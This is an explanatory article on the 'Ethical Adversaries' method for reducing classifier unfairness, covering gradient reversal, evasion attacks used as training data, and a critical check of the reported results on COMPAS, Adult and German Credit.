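# "Ethical Adversaries" (2020–2021): reducing classifier unfairness with two adversaries

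## Fair classification and adversarial learning before 2020

Ethical Adversaries is a method for training neural-network classifiers so that their decisions depend less on characteristics such as race, gender or age. Pieter Delobelle, Paul Temple, Gilles Perrouin, Benoît Frénay, Patrick Heymans and Bettina Berendt, of KU Leuven and the University of Namur, presented it in a 2020 workshop paper and published an extended version in *SIGKDD Explorations* in 2021. The method combines adversarial fairness, which trains a network to keep a second classifier from predicting a characteristic, with adversarial machine learning, a branch of computer security that studies inputs that make trained models fail.

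A bank that wants its loan model to ignore race can delete the race column from its data. This approach, "fairness through unawareness", fails because other columns carry much of the same information. Adel, Valera and colleagues (2019) point out in *One-Network Adversarial Fairness* that an address can strongly indicate race, and Delobelle and colleagues connect postal codes with red-lining, the practice of denying services to whole districts. The protected attribute, A, is the characteristic that decisions should not depend on. Ethical Adversaries uses A = 1 for the disadvantaged group and A = 0 for the privileged one.

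Delobelle and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm arises when groups differ in how often they get a favourable outcome, such as bail. Representational harm includes stereotyping, as well as models that work less well for some groups than for others. The paper addresses allocational harm, because denying someone a favourable outcome can have effects well beyond the decision itself. For example, if a system charges African-American borrowers more, some of them will fail to repay and need another loan, and the system will then use their defaults in its next round of decisions.

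### Measuring unfairness

Let Y be the true outcome, for example whether a borrower repays, and Ŷ the model's prediction, with Ŷ = 1 as the desired result. The demographic parity difference (DP) is the gap between the two groups' rates of positive predictions:

DP = |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)|

The demographic parity ratio (DPR) divides one rate by the other:

DPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

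The equal opportunity difference (EO) is again a gap, but only among people whose true outcome is positive:

EO = |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)|

Parity means a DP of 0, a DPR of 1 and an EO of 0. Take an invented lender with 100 applicants in each group:

| Group | Would repay | Approvals among them | Would default | Approvals among them | All approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
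| A = 0 | 60 | 45 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| A = 1 | 40 | 24 | 60 | 6 | 30 |

Here DP = |0.50 − 0.30| = 0.20 and DPR = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. Among those who would repay, the lender approves 45 of 60 in one group and 24 of 40 in the other, so EO = |0.75 − 0.60| = 0.15. DP and EO would be the same if the groups were swapped, so only DPR shows which group is approved less often.

Exact parity is rare in practice, so people who use these measures set a tolerance. The best-known tolerance is the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule. As Delobelle and colleagues describe it, an employment practice can count as having a disparate impact only if its DPR is 0.8 or lower. The lender's DPR of 0.60 is well below that threshold.

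Demographic parity does not account for true outcomes, and critics object that a decision-maker can satisfy it with token choices. Suppose the lender approves 20 more applicants from the disadvantaged group, all of whom would default. DP falls to 0 and DPR rises to 1, but the 16 people in that group who were refused and would have repaid are no better off. EO reflects this by staying at 0.15. Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity in answer to this objection, reasoning that the true outcome can justify a difference in predictions. Equal opportunity requires knowing the true outcome, however, and a lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

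The paper's verbal definition of EO requires Ŷ to be independent of A given Y, which covers people with either outcome, but its formula compares only people with Y = 1. The verbal definition is a stricter criterion called equalized odds, which Grari, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Fairness ROAD*, define as equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. A classifier can satisfy the formula without satisfying equalized odds. If the lender approves 30 of the 40 good risks and 20 of the 60 bad risks in the disadvantaged group, all three measures are at parity, but it approves 33% of bad risks in that group and 12.5% in the other. The paper's EO figures therefore do not measure errors of this kind.

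### Hiding the attribute from a network

Adversarial fairness grew out of domain adaptation, the problem of using a classifier on data unlike its training data. For example, a company might have labelled film reviews but need to classify book reviews. Theory suggested that a representation transfers well when no algorithm can tell from it which domain (here, films or books) an input came from. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer (GRL), which *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) used to build this idea into training. *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination* (Raff and Sylvester, 2018) then treated the protected attribute as the domain, so the rest of the method could stay the same.

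The network begins with shared layers, which turn a person's features into a list of numbers, the representation. It then forks into a branch that predicts Y and a branch that predicts A. If E is the error, or loss, of the target branch and D that of the attribute branch, the overall loss is

L = E − λD

where λ sets the weight of hiding A relative to predicting Y. Training adjusts the shared layers and the target branch to lower L. It adjusts the attribute branch to raise L, which amounts to lowering D. The attribute branch thus gets as good as it can at predicting A, while the shared layers change in whatever way makes that prediction harder.

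Standard training software lowers one loss throughout a network, and the GRL is a trick for getting both effects out of it. The layer sits between the shared layers and the attribute branch. A training step goes as follows:

1. An example passes through the shared layers and both branches. The GRL leaves the numbers unchanged on the way forward.
2. The software computes E and D, and each branch's weights move so as to reduce that branch's own error.
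3. The gradient of D, which gives the direction in which D changes, travels back towards the shared layers. The GRL flips its sign and scales it by λ.
4. Each shared weight w moves according to w ← w − μ(∂E/∂w − λ ∂D/∂w), where μ is the learning rate.

If increasing a shared weight that passes on the postal code would reduce both errors, the two terms in step 4 push that weight in opposite directions. With a large enough λ, the weight shrinks, and the target branch loses whatever the postal code contributed to predicting Y. This is why utility (how well the model predicts its main target) falls.

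Raff and Sylvester explain why penalising the whole network whenever it predicts A correctly would go wrong. The shared layers could learn to represent A very accurately while the last layer inverted the answer. The attribute error would then look high, but the target branch would still have all the information about A. Gradient reversal avoids this because the attribute branch keeps learning to give the right answer, so inverting it brings no benefit.

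Adel and colleagues adapted the idea to existing classifiers by inserting one new layer just below the output and placing an attribute classifier beside the original one. They also noted a degenerate solution in which the layer maps every input to zero, which hides A perfectly and is penalized only by the loss on Y. Some early results look worryingly similar. On a census dataset, Raff and Sylvester reduced the gap between the groups' average predictions from 0.075 to 0.000, while accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.4%. Their measure of consistency, which compares each person's prediction with those of similar people, reached 1.0000. A model that gives everyone the same answer also scores exactly 0 and 1 on these two measures, so they are not enough on their own to distinguish such a model from a fair one.

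A second experiment in the same paper used a diabetes dataset that records race and gender. Protecting race alone increased the gender gap from 0.046 to 0.071, while protecting both brought each gap below 0.004. Raff and Sylvester suggest that a model that can no longer use one informative feature recovers the information from others, which is also the weakness of deleting a column.

The adversary in Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) takes the model's prediction as input, whereas designs that apply gradient reversal to a hidden layer use the model's internal representation. Adding the true outcome to the adversary's input changes the fairness definition from demographic parity to equalized odds. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a model that converges must satisfy the chosen definition.

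In practice, an adversary's failure can be misleading. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network with a GRL to predict the sentiment of Twitter messages. The protected attribute was race, with African-American versus Standard American English as a proxy. They balanced the 166,000 training tweets so that guessing would be right half the time on either task. They then trained a new classifier, called a probe, on the finished network's representations alone, using the same architecture as the adversary and the same data.

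After 50 passes through the training data, the adversary's accuracy on race was 49.0%, no better than chance. The probe reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on a further 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without any adversary, the probe's accuracy was 64.5%, so gradient reversal had removed much of the signal, but far from all of it. The pattern was the same for gender and age.

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. Using five adversaries at once lowered the probe's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn its main task. They also built a more realistic training set in which race and sentiment were correlated, and on it larger adversaries left more information behind. They advise distrusting the adversary's score during training and checking with a separately trained classifier, preferably on unseen data.

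This result has two limitations. The race labels came partly from the wording of the tweets, which makes race unusually easy to recover from text. Also, a probe detects information that a model could use, but showing that the model's decisions do use it still requires measuring DP or EO on those decisions. Even so, the finding undercuts any claim that a representation is free of demographic information because the adversary failed to recover it. Delobelle and colleagues cite it alongside their own argument against relying on gradient reversal alone. Gradient reversal layers remain in use, for instance in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), which uses one to suppress demographic information in a language model.

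### Attacks on trained classifiers

Early work on adversarial machine learning dealt with real attackers, such as spammers who reword their messages to get past a filter. Researchers classify attacks by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the model by adding examples to its training data. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and slightly alters an input so that the model misclassifies it.

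Early evasion attacks worked on linear classifiers, and according to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, the idea that nonlinear models might be safer was gaining ground. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, showed that a simple procedure defeats both. Let g(x) be the classifier's score for an input x, positive for "malicious" and negative for "legitimate". Starting from a malicious input x⁰, the attacker looks for

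x* = arg min g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures how far the input has moved and d_max is the most the attacker can change. The algorithm computes the gradient of g, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score, and pulls the point back if it has strayed beyond d_max. It repeats this until the score stops improving.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on detectors that used keyword counts to identify malicious PDF files. Removing content can break a PDF, so they allowed only additions. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard type of classifier. Neural networks were harder to fool at first, because their score is nearly flat far from the decision boundary and the gradient gives little direction. Adding a term to the attack that draws the point towards known legitimate examples largely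 removed that protection. In a test on handwritten digits, a "3" altered without the term passed as a "7" but hardly resembled one, whereas with the term it looked like a mixture of the two. Biggio and colleagues mention adding the attack samples to the training set as one possible defence. Ethical Adversaries uses attack samples in essentially this way, but to improve fairness rather than security.

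An attacker often has no access to the real model. Biggio and colleagues simulated this by training a surrogate model on only 100 samples labelled by the real detector, then attacking the surrogate. Without the extra term, the resulting files evaded the real detector almost as often as before.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) sought to explain this in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. To a first approximation, moving an input a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the target model's loss by ε times the size of the target's own gradient, times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. An attack therefore transfers well when the target is sensitive to small changes and the two gradients point the same way. A complex surrogate's loss has many irregular dips and peaks that depend on its training sample, and an attack can get stuck on one that the target does not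 share. Simpler models have steadier losses and so typically make better surrogates. Experiments on digits, Android malware and faces, with targets ranging from logistic regression to deep networks, agreed with the analysis.

These results justify attacking a simple stand-in for a neural network, as Delobelle and colleagues do, but they concern misclassification in general. They do not show whether examples that expose *unfair* treatment in the stand-in do the same in the real model. Delobelle and colleagues list the transfer of fairness constraints as a topic for future work.

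Attacks aimed at fairness were still new in 2020, and *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (December 2020) notes how little attention they had received. David Solans and colleagues had used poisoning to influence the fairness of models whose inner workings they could not see, and tied their attack to demographic parity. Delobelle and colleagues describe this as concurrent work that generates examples in a similar way for a different purpose. Bogdan Kulynych and colleagues used poisoning to help people harmed by a system, by countering the effects of credit scoring. This was part of their wider proposal, Protective Optimization Technologies, for ways that people affected by an automated system can resist it from outside. Delobelle and colleagues suggest that the same proposal could serve as a basis for the attacks in their own method.

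## How the method of 2020 works

Delobelle and colleagues concluded that gradient reversal alone can fail or even make matters worse, so they added a second adversary that puts altered examples into the training data.

### The case against gradient reversal alone

Their argument begins with Lemma 1 of the anonymised draft that the University of Namur holds. It concerns the branch that predicts the protected attribute, which they call the Reader. Training with gradient reversal lowers the Reader's error through the Reader's own weights, and at the same time raises that error through the shared layers. The two weight updates are

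Reader: Δw_R = −αλ ∂D/∂w_R

Last shared layer: Δw_S = −α ∂E/∂w_S + αλ ∂D/∂w_S

where E and D are again the errors on Y and A, and α is the learning rate. The proof compares signs: the minus sign before D's gradient makes the Reader's step reduce D (gradient descent), and the plus sign makes the shared layer's step increase it (gradient ascent), as in every layer below. This is the training step from the previous section in other notation, except that λ now also scales the Reader's own update. That changes how fast the Reader learns, but not in which direction.

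The lemma proves that the Reader and the shared layers push D in opposite directions, as gradient reversal is designed to make them do. Raising D is not the same as hiding A, though the lemma does not prove that A must remain in the representation. Suppose the two groups are equally large. A Reader with no information about A does best by giving everyone a 50% chance of belonging to each group. Its cross-entropy error, the usual penalty for wrong probabilities, is then −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. A Reader that gives everyone a 90% chance of belonging to the wrong group has a higher error, −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30, but it can be wrong this consistently only if the representation separates the groups very well. Shared layers that raise D can therefore end up encoding A in a form that the current Reader gets backwards.

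Delobelle and colleagues describe such an outcome as the worst case and stress that the result is theoretical. It depends on whether the Reader keeps learning, because a Reader that does will correct an inverted answer, as Raff and Sylvester had argued. In the 2021 article, which gives the argument in prose without the lemma, Delobelle and colleagues make the stronger claim that the shared layers are still explicitly learning to predict A. The two updates do not support this, since the only term involving A pushes the shared layers towards a higher error on A.

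The stronger evidence is an experiment on COMPAS, a dataset on the risk of reoffending, with race as the protected attribute. Delobelle and colleagues trained a plain network and a network with gradient reversal (λ = 50), and recorded the last hidden layer's activations for people in the test set. They then trained a probe to predict from these activations whether a person was African-American or Caucasian. The probe was a one-layer perceptron, about the simplest kind of neural classifier.

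They report the results as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen African-American person as more likely to be African-American than a randomly chosen Caucasian person. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. A value below 0.5 means the classifier ranks most such pairs the wrong way round.

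On the plain network, which had learned only to predict reoffending, the probe's AUC was 0.71. On the network with gradient reversal, the fresh probe scored 0.92, although the built-in Reader's score of 0.44 would suggest that race was well hidden. Gradient reversal had made race easier to predict than it was without any fairness measure, even for a very simple classifier. This is worse than Elazar and Goldberg's result on tweets, where gradient reversal removed part of the signal.

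The difference is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from one dataset and one value of λ. Delobelle and colleagues report no repeated runs and do not explain how they split the data for training and testing the probe. The experiment shows that gradient reversal can backfire but does not establish how often this happens.

The draft of "Ethical Adversaries" judges the full method's representation by a t-SNE plot and reports no probe score for it. A t-SNE plot is a two-dimensional map designed to keep points close together if they were close in the original space. The two races are slightly separated in the plot for the plain network, clearly separated in the one for gradient reversal, and mixed in the one for the full method. The draft concludes that the full method makes A "a useless predictor".

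The plot is not enough to support that conclusion, because the last hidden layer has 32 units and a two-dimensional map of it can lose differences that a classifier would find. For example, in a later workshop paper, *A Take on Obfuscation with Ethical Adversaries*, Delobelle, Temple and colleagues describe the races in the plain network's plot as mixed together, yet the probe had reached 0.71 on that network. The full method's plot looks more mixed still, but its probe score could be anywhere from chance to about 0.71. Running the same perceptron on the third network would have settled the question.

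### One cycle of the method

The second adversary, the Feeder, works from outside the network. The 2020 paper introduces it through a fictional company that hires Alice, a security specialist. Alice has the dataset but cannot see inside the model, so she trains a surrogate model and attacks that. Her colleague Bob, an ethics officer, has access to the model's inner workings and represents the Reader.

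The developers own the network and could attack it directly. Biggio and colleagues had already worked out the necessary gradient for a simple neural network. Delobelle and colleagues say that secML, the software library they used for the attacks, would have needed heavy modification to handle a network with more than one output. They leave direct attacks to future work.

This example follows an invented loan applicant through the steps. She belongs to the disadvantaged group (A = 1) and repaid her loan (Y = 1). The example uses two of her features, income and time at her current address, both rescaled to between 0 and 1.

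**Training with the Reader.** The cycle starts with ordinary gradient reversal training, in which the network learns to predict that the applicant will repay while keeping the Reader from predicting her group.

**Fitting the surrogate.** The Feeder then fits an SVM with a radial basis kernel to the dataset. Its score for a person x is

g(x) = Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Here xᵢ is a person in the training data, yᵢ is +1 if that person repaid and −1 if not, aᵢ is a weight that training assigns, and b is a constant. Each repayer raises the score in their own neighbourhood and each defaulter lowers it, with γ setting how quickly this influence fades with distance. A positive total means that the surrogate predicts repayment. Delobelle and colleagues chose this kernel because preliminary results on COMPAS showed that it was expressive enough, and because Biggio and colleagues had given its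 gradient:

∇g(x) = −2γ Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ)

This gradient points towards nearby repayers and away from nearby defaulters. A second parameter, C, controls how heavily the SVM penalises training errors. To set γ and C, "Ethical Adversaries" tested every combination of six values of γ and five of C with tenfold cross-validation, which took 300 fits.

The applicant's score is +0.12, so the surrogate correctly predicts that she will repay. The evasion attack lowers that score by shifting her features against the gradient, by a distance of at most d_max. Suppose d_max is a straight-line distance of 0.2 and the gradient near her is roughly constant, at 0.6 for income and 0.8 for time at address. The attack then lowers her income by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and her time at address by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which reduces her score by 0.2 × (0.6² + 0.8²) = 0.20.

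| | Income | Time at address | Surrogate's score | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original applicant | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.12 | Repaid |
| Altered applicant | 0.38 | 0.24 | −0.08 | Repaid |

**Retraining.** The surrogate now predicts that the altered applicant will default, but the Feeder keeps the original label, "repaid". It adds her to the training set alongside the real applicant, and the network and the Reader train again on the enlarged set. The method has no automatic stopping rule, so users repeat this cycle until they are satisfied with fairness and utility. An example command on Delobelle and colleagues' code page sets 50 cycles with an attack size of 10, which would add 500 altered people.

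How closely the two adversaries work together depends on how the surrogate is trained. Biggio and colleagues advise an attacker who can query the real model to train the surrogate on that model's predictions instead of the true labels, so that it imitates the model. Delobelle and colleagues say that they build the surrogate on the same dataset as the network, and don't mention training it on the network's predictions. If the surrogate learns from the recorded outcomes, the Feeder receives no information from the network. Its examples would still affect the network and its Reader, but it would make the same attacks whether or not gradient reversal had left race in the representation.

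### Why the Feeder might improve fairness

The attack on the applicant does not use her race. It is designed only to make the surrogate wrong about repayment, and the 2020 paper states that the examples are not tuned to any fairness measure. In the 2021 article, Delobelle and colleagues say that the altered examples highlight unfair behaviour towards a certain population, and they "hypothesize" that retraining on them will make the model fairer. They give several reasons: the examples contain combinations of features that were rare in the data, they add noise, and they stop features from serving as proxies for A.

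For example, suppose the invented lender's data contain 100 people who moved recently, of whom 40 repaid, and 100 long-term residents, of whom 80 repaid. Suppose also that 70% of the disadvantaged group moved recently, compared with 30% of the other group. A model that uses only time at address will then predict an average repayment rate of 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% = 52% for the disadvantaged group and 68% for the other.

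The Feeder then turns 20 repayers into recent movers and 20 defaulters into long-term residents, without changing their outcomes. In the enlarged training set, 60 of 120 recent movers repaid (50%), as did 80 of 120 long-term residents (67%). The retrained model's average predictions for the real applicants are 55% and 62%, so the gap between the groups shrinks from 16 percentage points to about 7. If the altered people also keep their recorded race, they weaken the link between time at address and race, which gives the Reader less information to use.

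Retraining narrows the gap but makes the model overestimate the repayment rate among real recent movers, which is still 40%. The method also assumes, without ensuring it, that the surrogate's score depends most on proxies for race, since an attack changes the most influential features most. If it does, the gap narrows, but if the surrogate relies mainly on existing debt, and debt is equally common in both groups, the attacks make the model less accurate without making it fairer. Moreover, if the noise is what helps, random changes of the same size might work as well as attacks, a comparison that Delobelle and colleagues do not report.

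Delobelle and colleagues describe the Feeder differently in their paper for the 3rd Workshop on Obfuscation, which took place online on 7 May 2021, according to Hackers & Designers' *3rd Obfuscation Workshop Post-Script* (2021). Obfuscation here means hiding sensitive information by adding misleading data, and they compare the balance between utility and hiding A to the balance between service quality and privacy. They write that the strategy targets the Reader's outputs, and that the altered examples reduce the model's ability to predict the protected attribute.

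Taken literally, that would be a different attack. The Feeder would need a surrogate that predicts race, and it would move the applicant in whatever direction made her look like a member of the other group. It would seek out proxies for race by design, which would answer the objection about debt. However, the longer papers describe a surrogate for the network's main prediction, and a caption in the 2020 version assigns the target Y to the Feeder and A to the Reader, which tries to guess it. The obfuscation paper contains no new experiment and reprints the earlier t-SNE plots. It most likely describes an effect that the same algorithm was hoped to have.

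### Cost and impossible people

Fitting the surrogate is the slowest part of the method. Delobelle and colleagues put the time at O(n³), where n is the number of training examples. Twice as much data takes eight times as long, and going from the 5,278 people in COMPAS to the 32,000 in Adult, a census dataset, multiplies the time by about 220. Delobelle and colleagues suggest using faster ways of training SVMs. The attacks add time only in proportion to their number. Retraining can also slow down considerably, because the altered examples make the two classes harder to separate. Too few altered examples, though, may not change the model at all.

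The other limitation is that an evasion attack can produce records of people who are impossible or absurd. The attack changes each feature separately, which works well for images, where every pixel is the same kind of number, but data about people contain categories. To use "highest diploma" in an SVM, a developer has to split it into columns such as "has a Master's degree" and "has a PhD", only one of which should apply. An attack can change one column without the other, or set a value between yes and no. It can also combine features that are possible separately but absurd together. The article's examples are a child under ten who applies for credit online, and the same child with a PhD.

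Delobelle and colleagues checked some limits on single features but enforced no rules that link features. They reason that the training data already contain unfair patterns, and that rules about which people are plausible could add more unfairness, especially towards minorities. They acknowledge that leaving out such rules can conflict with business logic. A stricter method could check every step of an attack against a list of rules and undo any step that breaks one, or check only the finished example and discard it if it breaks a rule.

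The concern is reasonable for rules drawn from statistical regularities. If few women in a dataset have high-paying jobs, a rule that rejects unusual profiles would discard the examples that might correct the pattern. The concern hardly applies to rules of logic, such as the rule that a person has only one highest diploma, and the method could have included those without favouring any group.

The method relies on d_max instead of rules to keep altered examples valid. Delobelle and colleagues assume that an altered example is valid because it is close to a real one. They never saw an attack produce a child with a PhD, which they explain by the absence of similar people in the data, so that nothing pushes the attack in that direction. Biggio and colleagues, however, had warned that an attack can drift into regions without data, because little constrains the surrogate's score there. They therefore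 added a term that draws the attack back towards real examples. Delobelle and colleagues even describe reaching unseen regions as a purpose of the Feeder. A small d_max would limit the drift, but they do not report the value they used.

The 2021 article added this discussion of constraints, an analysis of the trade-off between fairness and utility, and a more cautious interpretation of the results based on 30 trials with randomly chosen training settings. Delobelle and colleagues had posted the original paper on arXiv on 14 May 2020 and revised it on 1 September, shortly before presenting it at the online BIAS 2020 workshop. *Introduction to the special section on bias and fairness in AI* (Calders, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the workshop's organisers accepted 7 of 21 submissions.

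## What the experiments of 2020 and 2021 show

Delobelle and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, Adult and German Credit, the three datasets that fairness researchers use most. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, a 2022 survey of 558 articles, counted 81 uses of COMPAS, 118 of Adult and 35 of German Credit, and documented serious weaknesses in all three.

### The three datasets

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to criminal records to create the dataset described in its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Delobelle and colleagues kept the 3,175 African-American and 2,103 Caucasian defendants, 5,278 people in all, with 12 features each and race as the protected attribute. According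 to *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016), which uses the same 5,278 people, 47% of them reoffended within two years (52% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones).

"Reoffended" here means that the police arrested the person again. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, the recorded outcome is biased, and a model can satisfy EO on these records without treating actual reoffenders equally. The dataset also contains an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's two-year file puts recidivism at 45.1% instead of 36.2%, although the error hardly affects accuracy or the false positive and false negative rates.

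The Adult dataset comes from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Delobelle and colleagues used records of about 32,000 people, with nine features and gender as the protected attribute. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* calls the task contrived and warns that accuracy and fairness depend heavily on the arbitrary $50,000 threshold.

German Credit describes 1,000 people who received loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, and leaves out everyone the bank turned down. It has 20 features, and 70% of the people are good credit risks. Delobelle and colleagues used age, split at 25, as the protected attribute. This avoided a well-known problem with the borrowers' sex, which can't be recovered because one code covers both single men and women who are or have been married. Researchers still use sex as the protected attribute,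 for example in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026).

### Results

The networks were small, with three hidden layers of 32 units each for COMPAS and German Credit and three of 128 units each for Adult. Delobelle and colleagues compared a plain network, a network with gradient reversal only (GRL) and the full method with both adversaries. They also listed results that other researchers had reported for their own methods.

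The last column of this table, which is not in the papers, gives each group's rate of positive predictions, calculated from DP and DPR. If p₀ is the rate for A = 0 and p₁ is the rate for A = 1, then p₀ = DP / |1 − DPR| and p₁ = DPR × p₀.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | F1 | DP | DPR | EO | Positive rates, A = 0 / A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, plain | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.466 | 2.192 | 0.449 | 39% / 86% |
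| COMPAS, GRL | 0.567 | 0.549 | 0.057 | 0.926 | 0.114 | 77% / 71% |
| COMPAS, full method | 0.794 | 0.793 | 0.026 | 0.840 | 0.008 | 16% / 14% |
| Adult, plain | 0.839 ± 0.009 | 0.763 | 0.173 | 0.296 | 0.096 | 25% / 7% |
| Adult, GRL | 0.612 ± 0.012 | 0.518 | 0.059 | 1.931 | 0.061 | 6% / 12% |
| Adult, full method | 0.814 ± 0.009 | 0.689 | 0.031 | 0.784 | 0.179 | 14% / 11% |
| German Credit, plain | 0.705 ± 0.063 | 0.624 | 0.018 | 0.929 | 0.198 | 25% / 24% |
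| German Credit, GRL | 0.710 ± 0.063 | 0.415 | 0.000 | undefined | 0.000 | 0% / 0% |
| German Credit, full method | 0.730 ± 0.062 | 0.640 | 0.006 | 0.971 | 0.175 | 21% / 20% |

Delobelle and colleagues do not explain the margins, but the margins match the 95% sampling error for a single test set containing a fifth of the data. For the plain network on German Credit, for example, 1.96 × √(0.705 × 0.295 / 200) = 0.063. Such a margin depends on the number of people in the test set and does not include variation between training runs.

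The results on **COMPAS** are by far the best. Accuracy rises by eight percentage points over the plain network, while DP and EO fall almost to zero. A positive prediction here means that someone will reoffend. The plain network predicts this more than twice as often for African-American defendants as for Caucasian defendants (DPR 2.192), whereas the full method predicts it slightly less often for African-American defendants (DPR 0.840).

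The published discussion of these results misreports two EO values. The 2.192 given for the plain network is its DPR, and the 0.449 given for GRL is the plain network's EO. GRL's EO is 0.114, so the full method still does better at 0.008, but by much less than the discussion suggests. In the anonymised draft, Delobelle and colleagues judged GRL's DPR of 0.926 fairer than the "opposite unfairness" of their own method. In the published versions, they say that GRL only appears fairer and cite the mistaken EO as evidence.

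On COMPAS, a positive prediction is the bad outcome, so EO compares only people who did reoffend. ProPublica's best-known complaint was that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. None of the three measures tests directly for this disparity.

**Adult.** DP falls from 0.173 to 0.031, and accuracy drops by 2.5 percentage points. Most of the fall in DP comes from predicting high incomes for fewer men. Their rate drops from 25% to 14%, while women's rises from 7% to 11%. The DPR of 0.784 is just short of the 80% rule. EO nearly doubles, from 0.096 to 0.179, so the model's ability to recognise high earners now differs more between men and women. The table does not show which group's high earners the model misses more often. Trade-offs like this are common. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*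 (2026) tested existing fairness methods on these three datasets and a fourth, and found that they shift unfairness from one measure to another.

Older methods have a reported DP near zero on Adult, but lower accuracy. Two of them, including Raff and Sylvester's, are no more accurate than a model that predicts an income of $50,000 or less for everyone, which would be right about three quarters of the time. A naive Bayes method by Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer does better, with an accuracy of 0.801 and a DP of 0.001.

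Delobelle and colleagues say that their method has the highest utility on Adult of any model with fairness constraints. However, Raff and Sylvester's 2018 results table includes an adversarial method by Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey with better accuracy (0.825) and better DP (0.001). Raff and Sylvester could not replicate that result, which might justify leaving it out, but Delobelle and colleagues do not list it or explain its absence.

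On German Credit, the full method reaches an accuracy of 0.730, against 0.705 for the plain network. In a test set of 200 people, that is 146 correct predictions instead of 141, a difference well inside the margin of error. EO improves slightly, from 0.198 to 0.175, and DP was already low.

GRL gives everyone the same prediction, so its DP and EO are exactly zero, which would normally indicate perfect fairness. If 142 of the 200 people are good risks and the model predicts that everyone is a good risk, its accuracy is 0.710. Its F1 is 2 × 0.71 / 1.71 = 0.830 for good risks and 0 for bad risks, which averages to 0.415. The accuracy and average F1 match the table. DPR is undefined because its denominator is zero when the model makes no positive predictions.

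A positive prediction here must mean *bad* credit, because the model puts everyone in the majority class, good credit, and makes no positive predictions. This contradicts the paper's convention, where Ŷ = 1 is generally the desired outcome. The other two models' results confirm it, since they make positive predictions for 20% to 25% of people, close to the 30% who are bad risks.

Delobelle and colleagues interpret the rise in DPR from 0.929 to 0.971 as a better chance of a loan for the disadvantaged group. If positive means bad credit, the disadvantaged group was slightly less likely than the other to be classified as a bad risk, and the rise means it lost some of that advantage. EO compares how well the model detects bad risks in each group. Only 58 people in the test set are bad risks, so a few predictions could change EO considerably.

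### Do the COMPAS figures add up?

The COMPAS results are the strongest evidence for the method, but the figures for the full method contradict each other. The arithmetic check below uses the published figures but does not appear in any of the papers.

The full method's reported accuracy of 79.4% is too high to be consistent with its rate of positive predictions. The method predicts that about 16% of one group and 14% of the other will reoffend, but about 47% of the people did. Out of 1,000 people, about 470 reoffended and the model flagged at most 163. Even if it was right about everyone it flagged, it missed at least 307 reoffenders, so its accuracy could not exceed 69%.

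Perhaps the model was predicting something other than reoffending. The F1 score makes it possible to test this without knowing the target. Let e be the share of wrong predictions, and let s be the share of people with a positive prediction plus the share with a positive true outcome. The F1 score is then 1 − e/s for the positive class and 1 − e/(2 − s) for the negative class, so the macro average is

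F1 = 1 − e / (s(2 − s))

With e = 0.206 and F1 = 0.793, s must lie between 0.9 and 1.1, allowing for rounding. The share of people with a *correct* positive prediction is (s − e)/2, so it is at least (0.9 − 0.206)/2 ≈ 0.35. This is impossible for a model that makes positive predictions for at most 16% of people.

This contradiction remains whichever target is chosen, so the five figures cannot all describe the same predictions. They may come from different runs or training cycles, or DP or DPR may contain a misprint. The other two COMPAS rows are consistent, and both imply that 46% to 47% of the people had a positive true outcome, which is close to the recidivism rate. But GRL's results on Adult are inconsistent too. The table lists its accuracy as 61.2%, but its positive rates are at most 12% and about 24% of people in Adult earn more than $50,000, so its accuracy would be about 64% even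 if every positive prediction were wrong.

### What the COMPAS models predict

The papers also describe the COMPAS target inconsistently. Delobelle and colleagues first define it as whether a person reoffended within two years, but elsewhere they mention *violent* crimes in that period. In the section on training, they say that the network predicts the COMPAS risk score, which they then split at 4 to separate low risk from medium and high risk.

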